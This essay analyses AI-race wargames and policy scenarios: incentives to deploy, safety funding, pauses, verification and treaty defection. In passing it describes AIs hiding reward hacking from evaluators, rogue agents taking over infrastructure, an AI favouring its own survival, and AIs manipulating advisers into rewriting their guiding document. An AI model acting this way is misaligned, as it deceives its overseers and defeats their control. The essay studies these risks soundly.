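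When rivals are also ready to deploy, a team that waits makes a good ending more likely but leaves them in control of the technology. In the three-team example, a team that never deploys its system removes one of the three dice rolls, which raises the chance of a good ending from 51% to 64%. Privately making its own system safer would raise the chance only to 61%. But the team still does better by deploying unless it values a good ending controlled by the other two teams at 80 or more out of 100. A team that plays for the official victory conditions in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* would value such an ending at far less.

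A team with a long lead has a much better reason to wait, because it could raise its chance of passing from 80% to 95% and still be first. If any of the 43 games had such a leader, that team deployed anyway or stopped for some reason other than safety. Fear of the runner-up may explain this, because in quite a few games the team or bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The length of the session may also matter, because after more than four hours people probably want to roll the dice and see how the story ends. That desire is a poor guide to what a real chief executive would do with a finished system.

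Facilitators typically roll a die to settle the ending even when the teams agree to slow down until they can verify with very high confidence that a system is safe, and nobody tries to break the agreement. The roll represents both the technical problem and the difficulty of governing such a technology globally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider it unacceptable for humanity's survival to depend on chance in this way, as it does in virtually all of the races they describe.

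### Should a team pay for research that its rivals can use?

The facilitators nevertheless think it is worth contributing to shared safety research even if others contribute nothing. The safety check makes this argument strong because players don't know in advance which teams will reach the last level, several often do, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. A team that withholds its results to punish free riders also leaves their systems more dangerous. In the example with published research, withholding the results would lower the joint chance from 0.857 to 0.608, and the team that did the research would lose 24.9, as much as each free rider.

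The earlier games also support the argument. Avin and colleagues found that cooperation on safety, along with some restrictions on destabilising uses of AI, seemed robustly beneficial, and that all players often needed both to do well. Players reached such agreements more easily when they began early and kept expanding them.

Players may fund alignment without slowing the race. In almost all of those early games, they kept racing even after earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. A company can sit on a joint safety body and still have most of its researchers working on the next level.

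Funding might even speed up the race. Players who feel reassured may deploy sooner, and research that makes a system more reliable may also make it more useful. Suppose that in the three-team example, published research raises each team's chance of passing from 80% to 85% but also enables a fourth team to deploy. The probability that all four systems pass is then 0.522, barely above the original 0.512. If the research had raised each team's chance to only 84%, that probability would have fallen to 0.498.

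The objection shows that alignment funding can't replace limits on the race, but it doesn't show that teams should stop funding alignment. If four teams are going to deploy anyway, raising each team's chance of passing from 80% to 85% raises the chance that all four pass from 41% to 52%. The danger is that players accept a safety fund in place of limits they could have negotiated, which the facilitators don't suggest they should do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the best chances in early recognition of the problem, years of building trust, and eventually international agreements with rigorous verification.

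Spending on safety could also make a rival feel less threatened. When two American companies race each other and neglect safety, the Chinese team sometimes responds with a military attack. A safety programme that the Chinese players could see might remove one of their reasons for attacking, although it wouldn't ease their fear of coming second.

### Alignment spending in other exercises

Other exercises provide less evidence. Participants in RAND's Day After AGI games, for example, never have to divide a limited number of researchers between safety and capabilities.

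NeuroMorph, a fictional company, makes this choice in the AI Futures Project's written scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. In the summer of 2027, after an incident, its safety team investigates why its AI seems to be cheating less on training tasks. The apparent improvement is largely because the cheating has become harder to detect. The company then raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress has meanwhile authorised $1.5 billion for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

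No one played this scenario, so it is evidence of what forecasters find plausible, not of how people choose under pressure. The timing resembles that in Intelligence Rising, since the company puts more resources into safety only once it has a specific reason to worry. Even then, it keeps 91% of its computing power for other work.

The rules for winning can also determine whether players pay for alignment at all. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which discusses a game for about 50 players, considers a set of win conditions that would give players a reason to keep the AI in check while sabotaging one another. The designer feels that having no win conditions would be more scientific, but thinks players need some way to win for the game to be satisfying.

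In the three-team example, each team gets the full 100 if all the systems are safe. If only one team could win, and all three had the same chance, a good ending would be worth about 33 to each on average. Published research that raised everyone's odds to 95% would then return only 11.5 to the team that paid 12 for it, so a team that cared only about winning wouldn't fund it.

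## What players believe about danger and time

Two players with the same goals can still disagree about whether to race, because neither knows how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, how much the first to reach AGI would gain, or how soon someone will get there. The model by Abraham and colleagues represents these unknowns as the shared cost *c*, the difference A − B between coming first and second, and the chance *p* that a round passes without AGI. A modeller can choose these values, but players have to guess them, and their guesses strongly influence whether they look for a deal.

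RAND's Day After AGI exercises are useful for studying those guesses because participants spend most of the session arguing about what a crisis means. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour meeting in which 10 to 16 people, with no preparation, discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the group, and the participants then debate courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. The crisis usually worsens in the second turn. At the end, the facilitator asks participants to look back at their first response.

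Soon after RAND published the first report on these exercises in October 2025, Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per session. The series has grown since. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants for a single scenario, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

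RAND invites people for their experience in government or their knowledge of AI policy, but the mix varies a lot. Across the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only officials, and another had one official among 12 participants.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts work out which judgements the recommendations depended on. This can show that certain beliefs and recommendations go together, but not which came first. Someone who already wants to confront China may be inclined to argue that coming second would be ruinous. RAND could test whether beliefs drive recommendations by telling half the groups that the winner's lead would last six months and the other half that it would be permanent.

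### How much the winner would gain

In Two Moonshots, China sets out to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims it already has. According to Predd and colleagues, participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Those who believed in one wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures.

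The participants who looked to cooperation were those who emphasised safety risks, not simply those who doubted this advantage. They were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's.

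An official can believe that AGI offers a large prize and also poses a large danger. With the numbers used earlier for the model by Abraham and colleagues, where coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, a country has no reason to break a mutual slowdown once the shared harm from racing exceeds 12. If the official thinks that coming second is worth nothing, the harm has to exceed 20. An official who believes strongly in the first-mover advantage may therefore still cooperate, but needs more evidence of danger. An official who thinks AGI is neither decisive nor dangerous has little reason to race or to negotiate.

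Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give the first country a durable advantage. This would be hard for an intelligence agency to judge, because it depends partly on what countries do after AGI arrives. RAND's Tsunami game covers this period as well as the development of AGI. A leader who gets AGI first but takes years to put it to use may gain little from the lead. RAND presents Tsunami as a start on understanding how AGI would affect relations between states, so the game is more useful for questioning whether the race has a single finish line than for predicting which leaders would cooperate.

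Belief in a decisive advantage can also make the race more dangerous, whether or not the belief is true. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this expectation would threaten American security. Frelinger adds in a podcast interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), that states are reacting to expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding. If Chinese leaders think Washington expects to dominate the world after reaching AGI, they have reason to fear an American lead even if Washington is wrong about what AGI can do.

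Frelinger and Mueller propose a remedy that draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. For example, once each superpower had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, neither had as much to gain by striking first. Under their proposal, the United States would make its AI industry similarly resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. This doesn't require China's agreement, which is an advantage over a treaty. But it mainly reduces the temptation to attack, and a government that still believes the winner takes everything would have as much reason as before to build AI quickly.

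Players can also get stuck because they treat the rival's pace as fixed. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Players worried that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China would worsen instability at home, and that the United States would lose economic and geopolitical ground if it slowed down. They found no easy answer, and there may not be one if China's pace is fixed. A negotiated slowdown would change the choice, but players will spend time on the idea only if they believe China might accept it.

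### A rival's AI or an AI out of control

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, the danger is an AI system built by a rival. American intelligence discovers that China has a system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. As it repairs Chinese networks, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to them. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive.

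RAND ran six sessions in 2025. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, many participants argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

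LING MAO's first visible act is to defend Chinese computers. A country that repairs its own software can plausibly say it is protecting itself, but the repairs also take away its rival's ability to spy on it or strike back. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one side's defence makes the other less safe. In Cyber Surprise, the American side's access is also running out, so it may lose that access if it waits for better information. The players started with little information about LING MAO or the progress of comparable American models.

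Robot Insurgency also starts with a cyberattack of unknown origin. It strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, amid reports of similar attacks around the world. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that autonomous AI agents with unknown goals are responsible, and that the agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

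In the first turn, before they knew this, participants discussed very different responses depending on who was to blame. They said an attack by China would be an act of war requiring a forceful response to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants would want China in a broad coalition against them. If an AI agent had gone rogue, the United States would need to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time.

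Once participants in Robot Insurgency knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of threat, set up in advance. But they still didn't trust China, and they asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

RAND's participants tended to recommend escalation when the threat looked like a rival's capability and cooperation when it was an AI that nobody controlled. The comparison between Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency is weak evidence by itself that the kind of threat explains this difference, because the scenarios also differ in their participants, damage and available options. The first turn of Robot Insurgency is stronger evidence, because the same people looked at the same attack and wanted opposite policies towards China depending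 on who they thought was behind it.

RAND's 2026 synthesis covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios include Cyber Surprise but not Robot Insurgency, so it doesn't provide a cleaner comparison. The other four are Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. The synthesis summarizes what players thought governments would need in such crises, including capabilities and response plans.

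The players' decisions depend on what they believe caused the attacks, and in Cyber Surprise the cause stayed uncertain. China might have ordered the attacks, lost control of its AI, or had nothing to do with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working with China is worth 10 points more than confronting it if an AI is out of control, but 30 points less if China ordered the attack. An official should then cooperate only if she is more than 75% sure that nobody is directing the AI. At 60%, she should confront China even though she thinks it probably didn't order the attack. Chinese officials who see attacks on their own networks face the same choice about the other side.

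Under this uncertainty, participants in Robot Insurgency looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be useful whoever was to blame. They suggested hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. The United States can do all of these alone. Doubt about the cause therefore makes officials more suspicious and also makes cooperation a lower priority, because they would regret cooperating if they had misjudged the cause.

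Participants wanted only limited cooperation with China. They wanted its help containing AI agents that had already escaped, which is different from agreeing to build less capable systems. In all four runs, at least some participants thought that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy it rapidly. An official could therefore ask China for help with the rogue agents while telling American laboratories to speed up.

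### Negotiating when time is short

Participants in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much time the government had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. AGI has arrived by the second turn if it means a system that passes a company's performance threshold, but the company's announcement may leave the government years to respond if AGI means a system that has transformed the economy and the armed forces. Even before anyone has contacted Beijing, an official who starts from the first definition is likely to think negotiation would be too slow.

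The company that says it has reached AGI also wants direct government support, so it has a reason to make its achievement sound important and urgent. Participants recognised that they needed to judge whether such technical claims were true. This affects cooperation as well as spending, because officials who can't check a claim that AGI has arrived may abandon a deal over a deadline that doesn't exist.

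Intelligence Rising is more informative about timing because its players can bargain with one another in every round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that endgame negotiations, when teams were under time pressure, usually failed. This fits their emphasis on recognizing the problem early and building trust over years.

Several things could explain why late talks fail. Near the end, the threat of punishment loses its force, as in the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues. A proposal to pause also looks suspicious when it comes from the second-place team, which would gain the most from it. And with only two policy actions per round, teams can't negotiate a limit, set up inspections and deal with everything else at once.

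But some of the failures may have more to do with the groups than with the timing. Groups that agree easily have probably made some deal by the middle of the game, so those attempting a first deal at the end are more hostile. The pace also matters, since players have only minutes to negotiate while real diplomats might have weeks. But players can settle the details of verification in a sentence, whereas real governments would have to work out what to inspect and who may do it. Early talks plausibly do better, but the games don't show how much better the same group would have done if it had started earlier.

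Believing in the danger is not enough either. Groups playing Intelligence Rising usually had an advocate for safety, but that did not ensure they did well in the endgame. Players also needed to expect the other teams to keep their word, and that expectation takes several rounds of kept promises to build.

Senior European officials ran into a similar problem in exercises with a much shorter time span. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Participants spent time debating whether this was a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one.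 They also concluded that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

In the second turn, an equally capable model from another developer appears, with few safeguards. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but it has no such leverage over copies people have already downloaded. Delay can therefore remove what governments were going to negotiate about, even if they are still willing to talk.

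### Whether a warning incident would help

Players have the best chance of a deal while AI is still weak, but the evidence that would persuade a sceptic tends to come later, from stronger AI. Scholars of technology policy call the general problem the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people understand a technology's harms, they can no longer easily change its course.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a game lasts five rounds and players will consider a deal only after an alarming incident. The chance of a first incident rises each round as AI becomes more powerful. The percentages are invented.

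| Round | Chance of an incident, if none has happened yet | Chance that one has happened by the end of the round | Rounds left for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4 |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 3 |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 2 |
| 4 | 40% | 59% | 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 84% | 0 |

An incident happens in 84% of games, but it comes early enough for a deal in only 32% of them if the deal takes two full rounds to negotiate and put into effect. If players have prepared enough to need just one round, this rises to 59%. Looking harder for early signs of danger helps about as much. If players could double the chance of convincing evidence in each of the first three rounds, they would have it in time for a two-round deal in 57% of games.

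This example assumes that the incident persuades everyone they need a deal, and there are good reasons to think it might. Officials in the European exercises saw that a crisis brings attention, money and political will, which governments could use to build lasting institutions. A public disaster would also alarm both sides at once, which is very valuable in an assurance game because each side needs to know that the other is frightened too.

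But an incident also shows what AI can do. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, an agreement could hold if a disaster persuaded officials to raise their estimate of the shared cost from 6 to 15, which is above the threshold of 12. If the same disaster also persuaded them that the country in second place would be helpless and get nothing, the threshold would rise to 20 and they would race anyway. An AI system that shuts down a power grid could easily have both effects. In Cyber Surprise, participants mostly concluded that the country in second place would be helpless.

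Some people will also have reasons to dismiss the warning. In the European exercises, the government had invested in FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and weakening a strategic asset. Officials also had to rely on the developer's assessment of its model's risks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In these games, China exploits Americans' real grievances about AI safety and lost jobs before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. After a campaign like that, an official could mistake a genuine warning about AI for foreign propaganda.

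A warning incident is most likely to help if it comes early, has a clear cause and doesn't make the technology look like a weapon worth having. Governments can't choose any of this, but they can prepare in advance. Shamir and colleagues' participants wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and international frameworks that could start quickly. The groups in Robot Insurgency wanted plans for rapid diplomacy because they doubted they could set it up on the scenario's short timeline. In one run, participants pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications network. The American and Chinese governments might then have no secure way to talk to each other, even if both wanted to cooperate.

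## Who can offer a deal, and what the sides exchange

Two governments that can communicate securely and share the same fears can still fail to agree, because each compares any offer with what it expects if it refuses. Negotiators call this fallback the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A government that expects to win the race has a good fallback, so it can turn down offers that a government expecting to lose would accept at once. The deals that both sides prefer to their fallbacks form the bargaining range. If no such deal exists, diplomacy can succeed only by changing what one side expects or wants.

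Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are dividing a future worth 100 points. If they race and keep control of AI, the US has an 80% chance of winning, and the winner takes all 100. If they lose control, both get nothing. A deal removes the risk of losing control. A US government that puts that risk at *r* will want at least 80 × (1 − *r*) points from a deal. China will want at least 20 × (1 − *r*), based on its own estimate of *r*.

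| Who is worried | US estimate of *r* | China's estimate of *r* | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Only the US | 50% | 5% | 40 | 19 | 41 |
| Only China | 5% | 50% | 76 | 10 | 14 |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 76 | 19 | 5 |

Relative to the last row, fear of a catastrophe widens the range by 36 points when Washington feels it, but by only 9 when Beijing does. The side that expects to win has more to lose from a catastrophe, so its fear does more to make a deal possible.

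### Two games with the worried government on different sides

Thomas Kwa played in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises that resemble the middle rows of the table. The first was set up similarly to Plan A, the project's proposal for how the US should handle superintelligence. The US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the participants expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

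In the second game, "Optimal China", China had the worried and competent government. It considered both the risk of extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players, who represented the leading AI companies, the AI safety community and Europe, acted as they thought their real counterparts would. China failed to reach a deal with the US, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to leverage. The US had more computing power and more international influence. It also made the offer in the Plan A game, and its fallback was to win the race while accepting some risk that AI would take over. China could therefore expect to lose if it refused, and it was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the long-term future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the US.

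In Optimal China, the Chinese government could be ahead of the US on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, and still have nothing to offer a leading rival that didn't care about takeover.

The table suggests that a deal should still have been possible, with the US getting between 76 and 90 points. But the Chinese government in this game had ruled out American dominance. If that means it needs at least 30 points, the two sides' demands add up to 106, which leaves no room for a deal. With a worried US, the same Chinese demand would leave 30 points to bargain over. China's goals may have hurt its chances as much as its weak position did, because they excluded the concession most likely to interest an unworried leader.

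These are single runs reported by one participant, and they could have differed in more than which side was worried. The AI player draws the AI's goals at random, and they can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in another run, where he rolled a character that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

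In Optimal China, the AI strongly sought power, within some ethical constraints. The same failed diplomacy might have ended well if chance had given the AI better goals. The two runs are therefore better evidence about who can get a deal than about what happens when there is no deal.

Many simulated AGI races end with one person taking over the world, according to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a 2025 podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. A president who took this seriously would have a reason to negotiate even if he expected an American company to win, because that company's chief executive might be the person who takes over.

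### Could China have pressed harder?

Kokotajlo agrees that China was in a difficult position, but he thinks it could have played more boldly. He would like to run the game again to see whether China can win by pushing aggressively for a deal early.

The sides would have to reach a deal quickly, because the scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence. In the run that Adler describes, each half-hour round represents a few months, so China would have perhaps three or four rounds. Real treaties take much longer. According to *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. Its author expects the moment when a president gets serious about superintelligence to be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. In that time, leaders can agree to stop something, but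 they would probably have to leave the inspections and the division of benefits for later.

A bolder China could try to change what the Americans believe. In the example where China needs 30 points, the US would settle for the other 70 if it put the chance of losing control at 12.5% instead of 5%. That change isn't huge, but China would need convincing evidence to bring it about. The American companies' safety tests in Optimal China missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. Kwa thinks good tests for power-seeking or persuasion barely exist in reality either.

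The AIs could also influence what officials believed. Kwa found that beyond a certain level of capability, every strategically important person needs AI advisers, and the AIs use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. He isn't sure that real systems will be as persuasive as those in the exercises. A player of another AI wargame, commenting on *AI 92 behind the curve*, noticed that the outcome depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion emerged.

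China could instead try to make the American fallback worse. A threat that lowered the American chance of winning from 80% to 73% would reduce the least the US accepts to about 69 points, which again makes a deal possible. Such leverage can change fast. At one point in Optimal China, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new chips, then became even more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of what remained. But threatening a rival's chip supply may provoke an attack instead of an offer.

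Kokotajlo's suggestion is plausible if the two sides were close to a deal, since small changes in belief or leverage could then have been enough to secure it. But if the American players were as indifferent to takeover as Kwa's account implies, starting earlier would probably have achieved little without better evidence of the danger.

### What a pause contains

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* gives a detailed version of the deal that a worried US might offer, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The basic exchange, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each can take time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

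A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog describes the United States as giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research. China gets access to research it doesn't have, gains time for its companies to catch up, and avoids a race it would probably lose.

"Pause" can refer to quite different agreements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one in which a coalition led by the US and China restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, but lets people keep using current AI systems that are safe. Plan A lets development continue at a slower pace for several years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan prohibits the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do most AI research, then halts development in the mid-2030s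 at systems that outperform top human experts. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Countries could accept a pause of this kind without giving up much material wealth. In Plan A the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, and countries then limit themselves to one doubling a year. An unworried government would have less reason to refuse a pause if it expected similar growth without superintelligence. But a government that wants superintelligence mainly for military dominance would still be giving up its main goal.

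Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the American and Chinese governments could share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about relative power. Access to algorithms and time to catch up might attract Beijing, but those concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

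This objection is hard to answer when the leader isn't worried, as in Optimal China. It is weaker when the leader thinks it may well lose control of its own systems, because part of the lead it gives up would only have brought it closer to disaster. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to nuclear nonproliferation, where the leading powers also restrained themselves somewhat to get a deal. He adds that a country's AI could be much more dangerous to it than its nuclear weapons are.

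The published plan also assumes that the leader has good judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which America has extra foresight and makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. The Plan A game made a similar assumption, so neither the game nor the scenario is evidence that a US government would make the offer. Plan A's creators put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%.

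Even a willing leader would have to settle how the two governments make decisions during the pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how each side could see and destroy the other's computing power but hardly explains how they would jointly decide what companies may do with it. Suppose American inspectors think a new system is safe and Chinese inspectors don't. Without an agreed procedure, China can accept the American decision or threaten to destroy data centres.

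### Why the winner's promise is hard to believe

A leading country might offer its rival 30% of the benefits of superintelligence in return for not racing. The rival has to hold back now, but the leading country would share the benefits later, when it may be too powerful for anyone to enforce the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even if the leading country's current leaders intend to keep their word, the rival also has to trust their successors and whoever controls the AI.

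In the table's second row, where only the US is worried, China can expect 19 points from racing. A US promise of 30 points is worth more than that only if China thinks the US is at least 63% likely to keep it. If China thinks the chance is 50%, the promise is worth 15 points and China should race. The US could raise its offer to 40, which would be worth 20, but it would then have more to gain by breaking its promise.

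Money wouldn't settle the matter if the rival's main fear were subjugation. A Chinese president might accept a smaller economy than America's but not a future in which Washington could disarm his country or choose its government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that cooperation in Intelligence Rising often required guarantees that each state would keep its autonomy after radically transformative AI arrived. Such a guarantee gives the state in second place a reason to let another state develop it first. The guarantee might include promises not to interfere in the other state's politics and to let that state keep its own means of defence.

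But it is still a promise by the winner. Governments could try to build that promise into the AI by having the developer train the system to respect other states' autonomy, but whoever can rewrite the system's instructions could remove the guarantee. Kwa noticed a related danger in Optimal China, which is that people under an AI's influence can rewrite the document that defines its intended behaviour so that it reflects the AI's own values.

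Plan A relies less on promises because it lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. Each country would build them with kill switches that its rival controls, or in third countries where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of American data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had added since signing.

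This is meant to keep both fallbacks roughly where they were. Without it, computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, and Kokotajlo thinks a renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much. The fallbacks could also shift in China's favour. If Chinese companies caught up enough to cut the American chance of winning from 80% to 60%, China could expect 38 points from racing instead of 19. It might then demand a better deal, and an American negotiator who foresaw this would hesitate to sign the original one. Destroying the new data centres would only partly solve this, because researchers would still know the methods both sides had published.

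Kill switches also offer little protection once someone has a superintelligence that can disable them. Plan A's other safeguard is to avoid a single winner. Publishing research and slowing the leaders would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels before anyone goes further. China would then get its share along the way instead of relying on the winner to share later. This makes the offer more credible to Beijing, but Washington would have to give up more of its lead early, which Friedman thinks it would refuse to do.

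### Bringing the companies along

An agreement between presidents achieves little if the companies building AI ignore it. In Intelligence Rising, cooperation usually came about when a government nationalised its company or brought it into a public-private partnership.

A leading company can also keep racing if it rejects a deal, which helps explain why it seldom stops by itself. Suppose Alphabet's players expect 30 points from continuing the race and 10 under a treaty. The American government can make up the difference through a partnership, for example by offering contracts, computing power or a role in a joint project. It can also nationalise the company, which removes the option of racing on its own. If there are two American companies, they may accept a rule that applies to both more easily than separate deals, because neither then has to worry about handing the lead to the other.

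The China team found this easier because the Chinese government has more say over its companies than the American government has over its own. Tencent's players could hardly expect to refuse an instruction and carry on as before. The American team faced companies that could lobby, resist or bargain for better terms, and it had to use one of its two policy actions on the effort.

Authority over companies makes a promise easier to carry out, but it doesn't make a government more willing to restrain AI. A China team with authority over Tencent can order it either to stop or to race. If the American president can't control Alphabet, Chinese players have good reason to doubt an American promise even when they trust the president. The US may therefore be better able to offer a deal, and China better able to carry out its side of one.

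Optimal China shows how much could depend on a single company. According to Kokotajlo, the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of the world's AI population at the start, and slightly more than half at one point. They shared essentially the same system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to an AI. When a power struggle broke out at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote those instructions. A treaty with Washington would have done little for China if the people controlling the computers weren't following Washington's orders.

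Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they are doing. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. One of the first steps he suggests is a limit on how companies use their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the US could show that it can control its companies before asking China to rely on a promise, and it would lose less of its lead than the race models assume.

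## How agreements fail: secret research, theft and attack

A government that can order its company to stop can also order it to continue in secret. Intelligence Rising handles this with a "defection check", in which the facilitator privately asks each team that has signed a treaty whether it is complying. How easily a team can cheat depends on how much effort the parties have put into verification.

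Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players agreed to slow the technology or develop it jointly in only a few games, and that at least one team with significant research capacity usually defected in those games. The defector's size matters because a treaty might survive cheating by a weak team for a while. A secret project has a 33% chance of success in a round with one unit of talent and an 80% chance with four.

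This record is consistent with most players being honest. If each of four teams has a 5% chance of cheating in any given round, the chance that all four comply for three rounds is 0.95¹², or 54%, so nearly half of such agreements would be broken. The check may also encourage some cheating, because when a facilitator privately asks a player whether she is complying, the question reminds her that she doesn't have to.

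Cheating becomes more tempting as the prize gets closer, as in the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team gains 30 points if it completes a secret project and loses 20 if inspectors catch it first, which they have a 30% chance of doing each round.

| Rounds the project needs | Chance of finishing undetected | Average gain from cheating | Detection chance per round that would deter it |
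|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | −2.9 | 26% |
| 2 | 49% | 4.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 70% | 15 | 60% |

Inspections that are just strong enough to deter a team from cheating when it is three rounds from AGI are too weak when it is two rounds away. The penalty also shrinks, because the other teams have less time to impose it. If a team one round away would lose only 5 points when caught, inspectors would need an 86% chance of catching it to deter it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a formal model in which verification likewise deters less as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near. In that model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since the cheat would suffer too, but only detection deters a state that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

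### Theft and elections

A team can also keep its promise to stop research and still advance by stealing the weights of a rival's model in a cyber operation. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, China has already stolen a rival's weights before the first turn.

If the leader in a race pauses development but keeps its best model for safety research, a rival that steals the model catches up without running any forbidden experiments. The rival gets the weights, but perhaps not the staff and monitoring tools that made the model tolerably safe to use. The leader has reason to expect this, so it may refuse to pause until it trusts its own security. Theft is therefore a bigger threat to an agreement that preserves one country's lead than to one that shares the technology. But secret research is also less attractive if a rival will probably steal the result.

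An agreement can also end without cheating, when a US election brings in a president who rejects it. Rounds in Intelligence Rising last two years, so a presidential election comes in every second round. If each election has a 30% chance of bringing in a president who withdraws, an agreement has a 49% chance of surviving two elections and a 34% chance of surviving three. Chinese players who expect this will want benefits early and hesitate to give up anything they can't quickly rebuild.

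### The Singapore Agreement

In one online game that Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated, the players negotiated an ambitious treaty and then destroyed it. He and several of the players published accounts of the game. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. China's player already knew the game. He expected participants from AI Safety Camp, a training programme, to be kind and to want a happy ending, and he asked to play China so that he could outmanoeuvre them. He hoped this would teach people in AI safety to be careful about cooperating with ruthless actors.

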